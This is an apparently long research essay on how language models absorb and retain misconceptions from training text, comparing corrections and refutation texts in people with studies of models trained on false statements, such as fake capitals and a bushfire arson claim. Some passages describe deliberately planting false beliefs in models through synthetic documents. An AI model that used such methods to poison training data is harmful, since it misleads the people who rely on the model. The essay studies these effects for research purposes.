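Work on other tasks partly supports this. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that models learning addition still performed well when up to 80 percent of the training answers were random. A model's own mistakes, which follow patterns, did more harm than random ones at similar accuracy. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained image classifiers on medical images labeled by another AI model and compared the effect of its errors with that of the same number of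 random errors. The AI's errors did more damage on two sets of images and less on a third, chest X-rays. Perhaps systematic errors sometimes preserve useful information, for example when the labeling model confuses only diseases that look alike.

### From arithmetic to health and history

A student who learns a false rule in algebra can use it to produce an answer to every problem of its type, just as with the true rule. Few false beliefs about health or history apply so widely. Someone who thinks that Napoleon was unusually short can't deduce much else from it. But in any subject, wrong answers don't cancel out when people give the same one, so that finding still applies to isolated myths like this.

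False medical claims also conflict with other things that people write. If vaccines contained microchips, a lot of text about vaccine manufacturing would have to be different. In Krestnikov's training text, little else depended on which solution was right, so the truth had less support from other text than it usually has. People's misconceptions may also be less consistent than an algebraic rule. Psychologists dispute whether naive physics is a theory, and students' answers change with the wording of a question.

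Krestnikov used text closer to ordinary writing by changing names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. The pairwise score is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version. But people's misconceptions are far less systematic than these name changes.

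Slocum and colleagues provide better evidence that consistency matters in prose. They trained a model on invented claims, starting with documents that were vague and sometimes contradicted the details of the false story. When Claude revised the documents to agree with the story, the model adopted the claim much more readily. Making the documents look more realistic had far less effect. Together with the arithmetic results, this suggests that consistent falsehoods have an advantage in ordinary text too. But the 59 percent figure comes from small models trained on mathematics, and there is no reason to expect the same number for beliefs about health.

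### Writers who are right or wrong together

Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions looked alike, and nothing indicated who had written them. In real documents, a model can also learn which kinds of writers make which claims.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers by whether they tend to be right or wrong. The researchers tested this with artificial arithmetic in which each symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. A label before each equation identified its writer. Some writers mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. The model then received equations from new writers who used three of the four symbols. For the fourth symbol, it predicted true answers from writers who had been right about the other three and false answers from those who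 had been wrong. In a second version, each of the original writers was right about a different pair of symbols, and this pattern did not appear.

Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, a small chat model, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 10 percent, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. They conclude that the model learned to answer as a truthful writer would. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge, is that it learned to say "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31 percent, a drop that is harder to attribute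 to chance.

For this to happen in ordinary pretraining, false statements must tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles whose events other researchers had labeled. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as "false". The result is therefore weak evidence that mistaken claims cluster.

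They also found that Llama 3 8B assigned the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model had evidently learned to match the accuracy of the preceding text. In their simplified models, a statement registers as false when it conflicts with the usual answer in the training text, so a myth that is itself the usual answer would not register as false.

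Style can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented biographies of 1,000 people in which texts in different styles gave conflicting facts. After training on equal numbers of each, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version 64 percent of the time, and higher than the social media version 61 percent of the time. It also favored texts without spelling mistakes. In another model family, the larger models favored newspaper style more strongly.

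Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text agree with most other text. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style, each supporting either the newspaper or the novel version. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the two versions had equal support, and reversed when nine in ten of the added texts agreed with the novels. So the preference follows agreement with the majority, which is often a good guide to the truth but would be a poor one when newspapers and textbooks repeat a misconception.

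### Whether reliable sources count for more

People give more weight to sources they trust, at least at first. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions immediately, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

Language models do not reliably give more weight to reliable sources when the source appears in a conversation. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them what figure a particular news outlet had given. The models changed their answers about as much for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones. An outlet's popularity had roughly twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models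 were no better at taking reliability into account, although they were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth. In a survey of 299 American users, most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source.

Models do better when they can compare two sources directly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used invented facts that models couldn't have learned in training, and found that they clearly preferred the more credible of two conflicting sources, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones and told them to ignore anything that wasn't clearly trustworthy. None of the models it tested followed this instruction every time.

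These tests measure how a model uses a source in its prompt. A separate question is whether reliable sources have more influence during training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people invented aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias was. One random string of letters marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training text, and another marked statements that didn't. The model was then trained on statements about new aliases. It learned more from those marked with the first string, although nothing in the second round showed that they were true. The effect was small but grew with model size. In a more direct test, though, the model learned best from statements marked with a string it had never seen, a result the researchers couldn't explain.

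Slocum and colleagues found almost no effect of credibility in more natural documents. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and the model adopted the claim equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model adopt the claim somewhat less, but this also made the documents more generic. The result may differ from that of Li and colleagues because Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, and clues about which documents to believe matter more when documents disagree.

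Developers can show a model where each document came from by putting its web address in front of it during pretraining. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens performed as well as an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that such models may learn to prioritize useful sources. But it also found that labels describing a document's topic worked about as well as the name of its website, so the benefit may come from sorting documents by subject rather than by reliability. Coarse quality ratings didn't speed up training in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer ratings did. All three studies measured general performance, which can improve even if a model repeats misconceptions just as often.

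## What remains after a correction

Developers can't keep every falsehood out of training text, so it matters whether later training on the truth can correct the ones a model learns. In people, corrections often work only partly. Someone can accept that a claim was false, remember the correction, and still draw conclusions from the claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

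Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave American students a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. According to an early report, a closet in the warehouse held oil paint and gas cylinders. According to a later correction, the closet was empty. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the paint, the cylinders or someone's carelessness.

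Students who read the correction gave an average of 3.4 such answers, hardly fewer than the 3.9 from students who never read it. Yet 80 percent of the corrected students remembered the correction. A third group read that a store across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They averaged only 1.1 such answers, although most remembered what the store sold. The claim about the closet therefore seems to persist because it explains the fire, not just because people remember it. A direct question alone would have missed most of this effect, since only 13 percent of all the students named the paint and cylinders when asked what was responsible for the fire.

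In another experiment, some students also read that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

| What students read | Answers based on paint and cylinders | Answers based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and cylinders, no correction | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Paint and cylinders, then a correction | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Paint and cylinders, then a correction and the rags | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Only the rags | 2.1 | 4.3 |

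The correction alone made almost no difference, but it worked much better when it came with another cause for the fire. This is probably because a correction alone leaves the fire unexplained, while arson can explain most of what the paint and cylinders had explained. But students who read about the rags still mentioned the paint and cylinders about as often as the other students who had read about them.

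These groups had only about 20 students each, and the result doesn't always repeat. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the experiment online with 78 people, using materials from Johnson and Seifert's longer 1994 article. A correction alone clearly reduced references to the paint and cylinders, but the study was too small to show whether a replacement cause reduced them further. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, report that several other experiments have found that it does.

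Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect. People may build a mental model of the event and revise it incompletely after the correction, or they may store both the claim and the correction and sometimes retrieve only the claim. Hey and colleagues tested these explanations with 435 people. Each read a news report whose sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. Credibility changed people's later judgments only if they learned about it before they read the claim and its retraction. This favors the first explanation, because people who learned about it afterwards could still have used it when retrieving what they had read. Some results did not fit the first explanation either.

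Mistaken ideas can also persist despite years of correct teaching. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults with many years of science education to judge statements as quickly as possible. The adults were slower and less accurate on statements that contradict a naive theory, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", than on similar statements that fit one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth".

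### How much a correction achieves

Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined experiments on science misinformation in 2023 and concluded that attempts to debunk it had, on average, not succeeded. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. They later found mistakes in how they had coded some results, according to Simmons (2025) in *Meaningless Means #4*. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) gives the corrected average as 0.11, from 245 effects in 75 studies.

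According to both critiques, the average is misleading even after this change because it combines two measures with opposite signs. One compares people who read a correction with people who read only the misinformation, and shows how much the correction achieved. The other, which Chan and Albarracín counted as negative, compares corrected people with people who never saw the misinformation, and shows how much false belief remained. Simmons compares averaging the two to judging a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as negative, would suggest that the diet did nothing.

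When Simmons separated the two measures, corrections reduced false belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 remained. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, used a different statistical model and put the reduction at 0.39. They defend the combined measure by arguing that debunking a claim means removing belief in it, not just weakening it. They also found signs that researchers leave weak results of both kinds unpublished, and these two biases partly cancel when the measures are combined. But judging whether corrections help requires the separate figures, which suggest that a correction undoes about half of the misinformation's effect on belief. This estimate is very rough because only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects, and Simmons warns against citing any average of such different studies.

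Conspiracy beliefs seem harder to change. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes Lukasz Stasielowicz's synthesis of 56 samples, in which the average intervention reduced such beliefs by 0.16. Interventions worked better when they checked specific claims or offered another explanation of the event, which fits the finding about replacement causes. Most of the studies measured beliefs only immediately after the intervention, so they can't show whether the change lasted.

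### A false story about bushfires

During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, some people kept blaming arsonists after the claim had been debunked. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* cites this as a real-world example of the continued influence effect. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested what a language model learns from the same claim. Facebook posts had reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people over bushfire-related offences, and had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

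Tian and Rizoiu continued the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mostly neutral text that included 100 short passages. The passages came from the false posts, from corrected versions of those posts, or from more neutral text, with three training runs for each. Each trained model then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Assertions of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Of the 15 assertions, 13 were in answers to the 10 requests that didn't mention arson. The three runs on false posts ranged from 2 to 8 answers with the assertion out of 12.

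Only seven of the 15 assertions of the story gave the figure 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search of the answers for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the false ones. To find out which part of the posts led to the false answers, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| What the training passages reported | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
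|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people charged | 0 | 5 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models evidently learned about the arrests from the wording, whatever the number. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with human memory, in which the gist of a text lasts longer than exact details. The outcomes are similar, but the models' errors may have a simpler cause, which is that they were bad at numbers generally. They gave the wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers after the corrected posts and in 17 after the false ones.

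The same doubt applies to the decline in replies of 183. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true figure is 24, so a reply above either threshold led to a wrong conclusion. As training on the false posts went on, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. Most of them turned into 133, which is still above both thresholds, and wrong conclusions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The posts may have left a lasting impression that the number was large, but they explain only part of the errors, because the models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and their wrong conclusions rose from 55 to 68.

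None of these results measures continued influence in the psychologists' sense, because the "corrected" models were trained on corrected posts from the start. The nearest thing to a correction was four prompts that explained the difference between the legal categories. With these prompts, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts included a claim of an arson arrest. Johnson and Seifert's students, by contrast, kept using the claim about the closet after reading its correction, but they had to answer from memory, while the models had the explanation in the prompt.

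### Correct capitals and wrong decisions

In a separate study of capital cities, Tian and Rizoiu did correct models after training them on falsehoods. To test whether a correction changed more than the direct answer, they used a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The rule picks the city that best fits the answers, and a single wrong answer can't change the result. Random picks would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

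They first trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 96 to 100 percent of the time. But in the game, their answers led to the false capital only 3 to 21 percent of the time, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more than for models trained on true statements.

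Part of this gap comes from the direct measure, which records only which capital scores higher. The two smallest models had also read 465 true statements per country. If they copied frequencies, then after 1,000 false statements they would give the false capital a probability of 1,000/1,465, or 68 percent. The false capital would score higher in every direct comparison, even though the true capital would still have a probability of 32 percent. With 500 false statements, copying frequencies would give a nearly even split, and the false capital scored higher in 55 percent of the comparisons.

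Tian and Rizoiu then retrained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the true capitals. They did three runs where the earlier training had replaced the true statements with false ones, and three where it had included both true and false statements.

| | False statements replaced the true ones | False statements stood beside the true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons won by the truth after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
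| Game accuracy before correction | 81–94% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |
| False capital picked after correction | 25 of 825 games | 31 of 825 games |

In both versions, a direct question would suggest that the correction had worked, but the models trained on falsehoods in place of the truth played the game no better than chance afterwards. Models that had never read the falsehoods scored 88.4 percent after the same correction, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the failure. A lingering belief in the false capitals doesn't explain it either, since the game rarely ended on one. The models answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. They had lost the ability to answer this kind of question, even though they ranked the capitals correctly. The students, by contrast, went on explaining the fire with paint and gas cylinders.

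Most of the ability survived when the false statements had appeared beside true ones. The fall from 88.8 to 82.7 percent may not be due to the falsehoods, since models never trained on them did better in some runs and worse in others, and several of these models also ended below 80 percent. The false capitals did have a lasting effect. After correction, the models still favored the true capital, but by a much smaller margin than models never trained on the falsehoods, about 5 compared with 13 to 17 on a logarithmic scale. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for models never trained on the falsehoods.

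This trace resembles what Shtulman and Valcarcel found in adults, who knew the science but were slowed by an older idea. The causes probably differ. The adults' intuitions often come from everyday experience, while the models were trained on 1,000 false sentences per country, and the correction only partly reversed the effect of that training.

The version with both kinds of statement is the better guide to popular misconceptions, because real training text usually contains the truth as well as the error. The collapse in the other version is a good reason to test more than direct answers after a correction, but it comes from three runs of one small model, and nobody yet knows how general it is. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with a Llama model, even the versions that had never been trained on the falsehoods became bad at the game after correction.

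Leaving a falsehood out of later training did not remove it. After further training on geography texts that omitted the affected countries, the models gave the false capital in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. So the models needed training on the true capitals. They had no obvious need for a replacement explanation, because in next-token training each true statement makes the true answer more probable whether or not it explains anything. Refutation texts, which do supply an explanation, might still help models for other reasons.

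### Corrections inside a conversation

Within a conversation, a model has both the claim and its retraction in its context, and its typical mistake can be the opposite of the human one. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All ten chose candidate B when told that B had priority. The researchers then withdrew that statement. The models correctly switched 93 percent of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but they kept B only 47 percent of the time when B had the highest score and was therefore still the right choice.

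The models often seem to have given up a conclusion because they lost one reason for it, whereas Johnson and Seifert's students kept drawing conclusions from a claim after losing the reason to believe it. The tasks also differed, because only the models had another good reason to keep their answer. In two sets of logic problems, the models were again worse at keeping a correct answer than at switching, but on questions about changing situations they were somewhat worse at switching. Writing out a short line of reasoning raised the 47 percent to 75, while instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less.

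Models look more like people when a prompt contains an error that nobody retracts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added wrong equations to mathematics problems that models could otherwise solve. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent, and an instruction to correct any errors raised it only to 88. Eight models given that instruction were 10 to 72 percent less accurate than they were without the equations. Connor Desai and Reimers note that warnings don't fully protect people from misinformation either. But the models may have been following the user rather than holding on to a claim. They did about as badly without any instruction about errors as they did when told to accept everything in the prompt.

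Other people's answers can also act as a correction. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers and let the models reconsider. The models abandoned 16 percent of their correct answers when the peers disagreed with one another, and 63 percent when all six gave the same wrong answer. They fixed 33 percent of their errors when the peers disagreed, and only 52 percent when all six gave the right answer. Citing Johnson and Seifert, Qu and colleagues suggest that an answer without an explanation may be enough to create doubt but not to repair a mistake. They also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and this simpler explanation is hard to rule out.

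Models seldom correct themselves unless asked to. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three small models could recognize as wrong when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet answer correctly when asked where she was born. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they took it back at most 26 percent of the time, and less than 2 percent of the time in one test.

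This looks like the student who remembers the correction and still blames the paint, except that no one had corrected the models. Yang and Jia trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using a model's internal activity. The probes often classed a model's wrong answers as true at the moment it gave them, even though its answers to separate questions contradicted them. The test included both correct and wrong answers, and the models took back more than 70 percent of them when the researchers shifted that activity toward "false".

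## How refutation texts work on people

The students who read about the warehouse fire relied less on the paint and gas cylinders when the correction included another cause. A refutation text also combines a correction with an explanation. Education researchers have tested such texts since the 1980s, mostly on science topics. The table shows a short refutation text about the seasons beside an ordinary explanatory text on the same point.

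| Part | Refutation text | Ordinary explanatory text |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception | Many people think that winter comes when the Earth is farther from the sun. | |
| Refutation | This is wrong. | |
| Explanation | Winter comes because the Earth's axis is tilted. In January, the northern half of the Earth leans away from the sun. The sun stays low in the sky there and the days are short, so the ground gets less heat. The Earth is closest to the sun that same month. | Winter comes because the Earth's axis is tilted. In January, the northern half of the Earth leans away from the sun. The sun stays low in the sky there and the days are short, so the ground gets less heat. The Earth is closest to the sun that same month. |

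A reader could learn the truth from either text, but someone who reads only the ordinary one might not notice that it conflicts with what they already believe. They might even combine the text's explanation with their own and conclude that the tilt causes winter by moving the northern half farther from the sun.

### Why refutation might help

In 2014, the psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien proposed an explanation called the Knowledge Revision Components framework, or KReC. Butterfuss and Kendeou (2021), in *KReC-MD*, set out its five principles, which apply to the seasons as follows:

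1. Encoding: what a reader has stored in long-term memory stays there, so no text can erase the distance story.
2. Passive activation: a text automatically brings related memories to mind, whether or not they help. Reading about winter and the sun can bring back the distance story.
3. Co-activation: the old and new ideas have to be active at the same time. A refutation text makes this likely by stating one just before the other.
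4. Integration: the reader links the two ideas in memory, so that thinking of one later tends to bring back the other.
5. Competing activation: the tilt, the low sun and the short days all support one another and the correct idea. These connections draw activation to the correct idea, and because the total amount of activation is limited, less is left for the distance story.

On this account, a successful correction makes the old idea come to mind more weakly but doesn't remove it. That would explain why a corrected claim can still influence people. Butterfuss and Kendeou also cite experiments in which people slowed down at a sentence that contradicted their misconception. They slowed down less if the text had already explained the correct idea.

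George Posner and colleagues proposed in 1982 that people give up an idea when they become dissatisfied with it and see a plausible alternative that explains more. On this account, a refutation text would create the dissatisfaction by setting the two ideas against each other. *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* calls the result cognitive conflict and treats it as fundamental to conceptual change. In KReC, by contrast, the process is largely automatic, and a good explanation helps by reducing the conflict.

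There is some evidence that refutation texts help readers notice their mistakes. In *Refuting Overconfidence*, students read either a standard text or a refutation text about statistics. Among those who read the standard text, students with more misconceptions understood less and overestimated how well they had understood. Neither relationship appeared among those who read the refutation text.

Other evidence casts doubt on how much the explanation matters. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues on myths about the brain. Some participants read only the myth and "This statement is false", while others also read an explanation averaging 56 words. The two versions reduced belief equally well, even a month later. KReC predicts that the explanation would help, though 56 words may be too few to build a well-connected alternative.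 A bare correction worked better here than in the warehouse experiments, where it did almost nothing, perhaps because rejecting a myth about the brain doesn't leave an event unexplained.

Both KReC and the dissatisfaction account assume that the reader already holds the misconception. Prebunking instead warns people about a false claim before they meet it. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, give the example of warning people that they may soon hear that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, and telling them that no evidence supports this. A prebunk may also describe common tricks, such as citing only the data that support a claim. The same text can correct one reader's belief and forewarn another who has never heard the claim. The second reader has no misconception to weaken, so the text has to work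 by preparing them to recognize the claim as false.

### How large the effect is

Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people. Refutation texts had an average advantage of g = 0.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.51. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (M<sub>refutation</sub> − M<sub>comparison</sub>) / SD

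Here M is a group's average score, SD is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, g = 0.41 means a difference of about six points. If scores are normally distributed, the average reader of a refutation text scores higher than about 66 percent of the comparison group.

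Schroeder and Kucera included only studies in which the comparison group received the same general information. Their figure therefore measures the benefit of refuting a misconception beyond that of teaching the truth. It isn't comparable with the 0.48 that Simmons calculated for corrections of science misinformation, because the comparison groups in that analysis read no correction.

The true average may be lower than 0.41, because unfavorable results may be missing from the literature. When Schroeder and Kucera used a standard method to adjust for this, the estimate fell to 0.28. Refutation texts tend to be longer than the texts they are compared with, but this probably doesn't explain their advantage, since the effect was 0.45 where the two texts differed in length by less than 10 percent.

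Danielson and colleagues covered much of the same literature and more, in a review of 76 studies, 294 effect sizes and 10,265 people. Compared with other texts on the same subject, refutation texts raised accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered inaccurate ones by 0.38. They had no reliable effect on attitudes or emotions, though few studies measured these. The effect on beliefs was somewhat smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones (0.31 against 0.39), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

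Danielson and colleagues also examined 26 moderators (features that might make the effect larger or smaller) and found that none made a reliable difference. The moderators included the scientific field, whether the topic was controversial, the readers' level of education, the style of the text, and the time between reading and testing.

Refutation texts evidently work better in some studies than in others, for reasons the 26 moderators didn't identify. For accurate beliefs, the 95 percent prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, ran from −0.53 to 1.26. Danielson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests had too few studies to detect a difference. For example, only five studies took place outside North America and Europe.

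They nevertheless suggest that the lack of moderators favors KReC, because a basic memory process should work similarly across readers and topics. This support is weak because the tests may have missed real differences and didn't measure what was active in anyone's memory.

### Two weeks later

Studies disagree about how long the benefit lasts, and most have used only one topic. Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, tested 95 undergraduates on six common misconceptions. Each student read refutation texts about three of them and ordinary explanatory texts about the other three. The ordinary texts were nearly identical to the refutation texts but didn't state and refute the misconception.

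| Misconceptions accepted | Before reading | Right after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary explanatory text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, acceptance of the misconception was still 32 percentage points lower than at the start for the refutation texts and 21 points lower for the ordinary ones. The ordinary texts therefore produced about two-thirds as much improvement without any refutation. Both kinds of text gave the same explanations, so the extra 11 points probably came from the few sentences that stated and rejected the misconception.

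The students also rated how surprising and how confusing they found each text. Among students who had accepted a misconception, each additional point on the five-point surprise scale nearly doubled the odds that they would reject it two weeks later. Confusion made no reliable difference. Refutation texts surprised students more than ordinary texts did, and Mason and Geller conclude that surprise accounts for part of the refutation texts' advantage. Their estimates imply that this part was small, about a fifth right after reading and an eighth after two weeks.

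The result suggests that noticing their mistake helps readers. But Mason and Geller measured surprise without manipulating it, so they can't show that surprise caused the change. Students who read more carefully may have been more surprised and also remembered more.

### One corrected answer or a changed understanding

Many researchers who study conceptual change doubt that a single text can do more than correct a single proposition. Danielson and colleagues partly agree. Someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility may treat this as an isolated fact and understand no more about viruses or fertility than before. But learning how the greenhouse effect works may change how a person thinks about global warming, because many other ideas depend on it.

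Refutation texts help people explain things in their own words, so they teach more than answering "false" to a particular statement. Danielson and colleagues found an effect of 0.39 on open-ended questions and 0.45 on closed ones, such as multiple-choice. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts through a fine-grained measure*, refutation texts improved people's explanations but not their true-or-false answers. But a person can write a good explanation by remembering the one in the text, so a test of broader change would have to ask about something the text didn't cover.

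### Whether repeating a myth strengthens it

A refutation text has to repeat the misconception, and repetition makes statements seem truer. Some psychologists therefore worried that a correction could strengthen people's belief in a myth, which they called a backfire effect. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues described three versions in 2012. In the familiarity version, the correction makes the myth more familiar, or introduces it to people who had never heard it. In the overkill version, too many counterarguments make the correction hard to follow. In the worldview version, people resist a correction that threatens their values, as a student might resist evolution if they see it as a threat to their religion.

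Danielson and colleagues report that later research has found backfire effects to be rare and small. Their own synthesis showed no sign of widespread backfire, though its averages can't rule it out completely. The comparison groups read accurate texts, so a negative result could simply mean that a refutation text helped less than an ordinary one.

Their results allow a rough check on whether refutation often teaches myths to people who didn't believe them. If it did, the effect should be smaller in studies that included people with accurate beliefs. It was 0.38 in those studies and 0.36 in studies that excluded such people.

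Mason and Geller's experiment provides a more direct test because it measured students' beliefs before they read anything. A familiarity effect should be strongest after a delay, when people may remember the myth but forget that it was false. Acceptance of the myth rose from 21 to 29 percent over the two weeks, but it remained far below the original 61 percent. The evidence is therefore against a general familiarity backfire in people. It doesn't settle whether repeating the myth does harm when a model is trained on refutations.

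### Corrections in chatbot replies

People in experiments may read more carefully than they do elsewhere. Many also take a test before reading, which could bring the misconception to mind. Danielson and colleagues cite an experiment that gave this test to only some participants. Taking the test helped, but refutation texts still worked better than ordinary ones overall.

The evidence on careful reading is less clear. In four studies where people read outside a course and without supervision, the effect right after reading was 0.24, not distinguishable from zero. When Danielson and colleagues instead measured change from a pretest, the effect was 0.58 across four studies in the same kind of setting. Mason and Geller's students read online and still benefited, although they received course credit and the analysis left out anyone who didn't finish.

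Corrections are easier to miss in a chatbot's reply, where other material may surround them. *Pushback in a Haystack* studied this with 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. They read replies to students who wanted study resources about a false statement from an exam question. Such replies averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any objection. The workers were told their task was to judge the suggestions and pick out useful search terms. They also rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading each reply.

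Each worker saw one of four kinds of reply:

- an explicit refutation, with wording such as "is false"
- an indirect objection, such as calling the statement an oversimplification
- praise or confirmation followed by an indirect objection
- praise or confirmation alone

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered accuracy ratings for the false statement. Even then, in their final ratings, English speakers judged it inaccurate only 47 percent of the time and German speakers 44 percent. After an indirect objection, the figure was 29 percent in both languages.

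Among Chinese speakers, explicit refutation had no reliable effect. Their ratings fell reliably only when the reply first praised or confirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. This may be because Chinese speakers are more used to indirect criticism and so recognize it more easily. But the Chinese speakers also reported more education than the other two groups, and each combination of language and reply type had only about 25 people.

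Language models wrote the replies, which differed in more than the wording of their objections, so that wording may not explain all the differences between conditions in any of the three languages. The study also didn't test complete refutation texts, since a reply could call a statement false without explaining what was true.

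## Refutations and labelled falsehoods as training data

A language model learns from a refutation text by predicting each token, including the words that state the myth. The training loss is computed the same way for claims the text endorses and claims it rejects. Refutations that help people might therefore help a model less, or even teach it the myth.

### What the loss rewards

The table shows three of the predictions a model makes when it trains on the refutation text about the seasons.

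| Text so far | Next token | What training makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Many people think that winter comes when the Earth is | farther | The myth, after "many people think" |
| … farther from the sun. This is | wrong | A denial, after the myth |
| … wrong. Winter comes because the Earth's axis is | tilted | The truth, after a denial |

The loss on these tokens is

−log p̂(farther | text so far) − log p̂(wrong | text so far) − log p̂(tilted | text so far)

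All three terms count equally, and none of them involves a plain question such as "Why is it colder in winter?" The model's answer to that question depends on how far training in one context carries over to another.

What a model learns from a refutation probably carries over to other texts to some extent, because the same weights produce every prediction. If the model relied mainly on the words "winter comes when the Earth is", it would become more likely to continue them with "farther" wherever they appeared, including in texts that endorse the myth. But it could predict better by also using the opening phrase "many people think", which often introduces a mistake. It would then learn to predict the myth mainly after that phrase. The truth should carry over more easily, because "Winter comes because the Earth's axis is tilted" looks much the same in a refutation as in a textbook.

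The effect of the myth's words also depends on how well the model already predicts them. Training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model already gives "farther" a probability of 0.9, this factor is 0.1. If it gives the key word of an obscure falsehood a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, so the increase is about ten times as large. A refutation could therefore introduce an obscure myth to the model, but should do little to reinforce a famous one.

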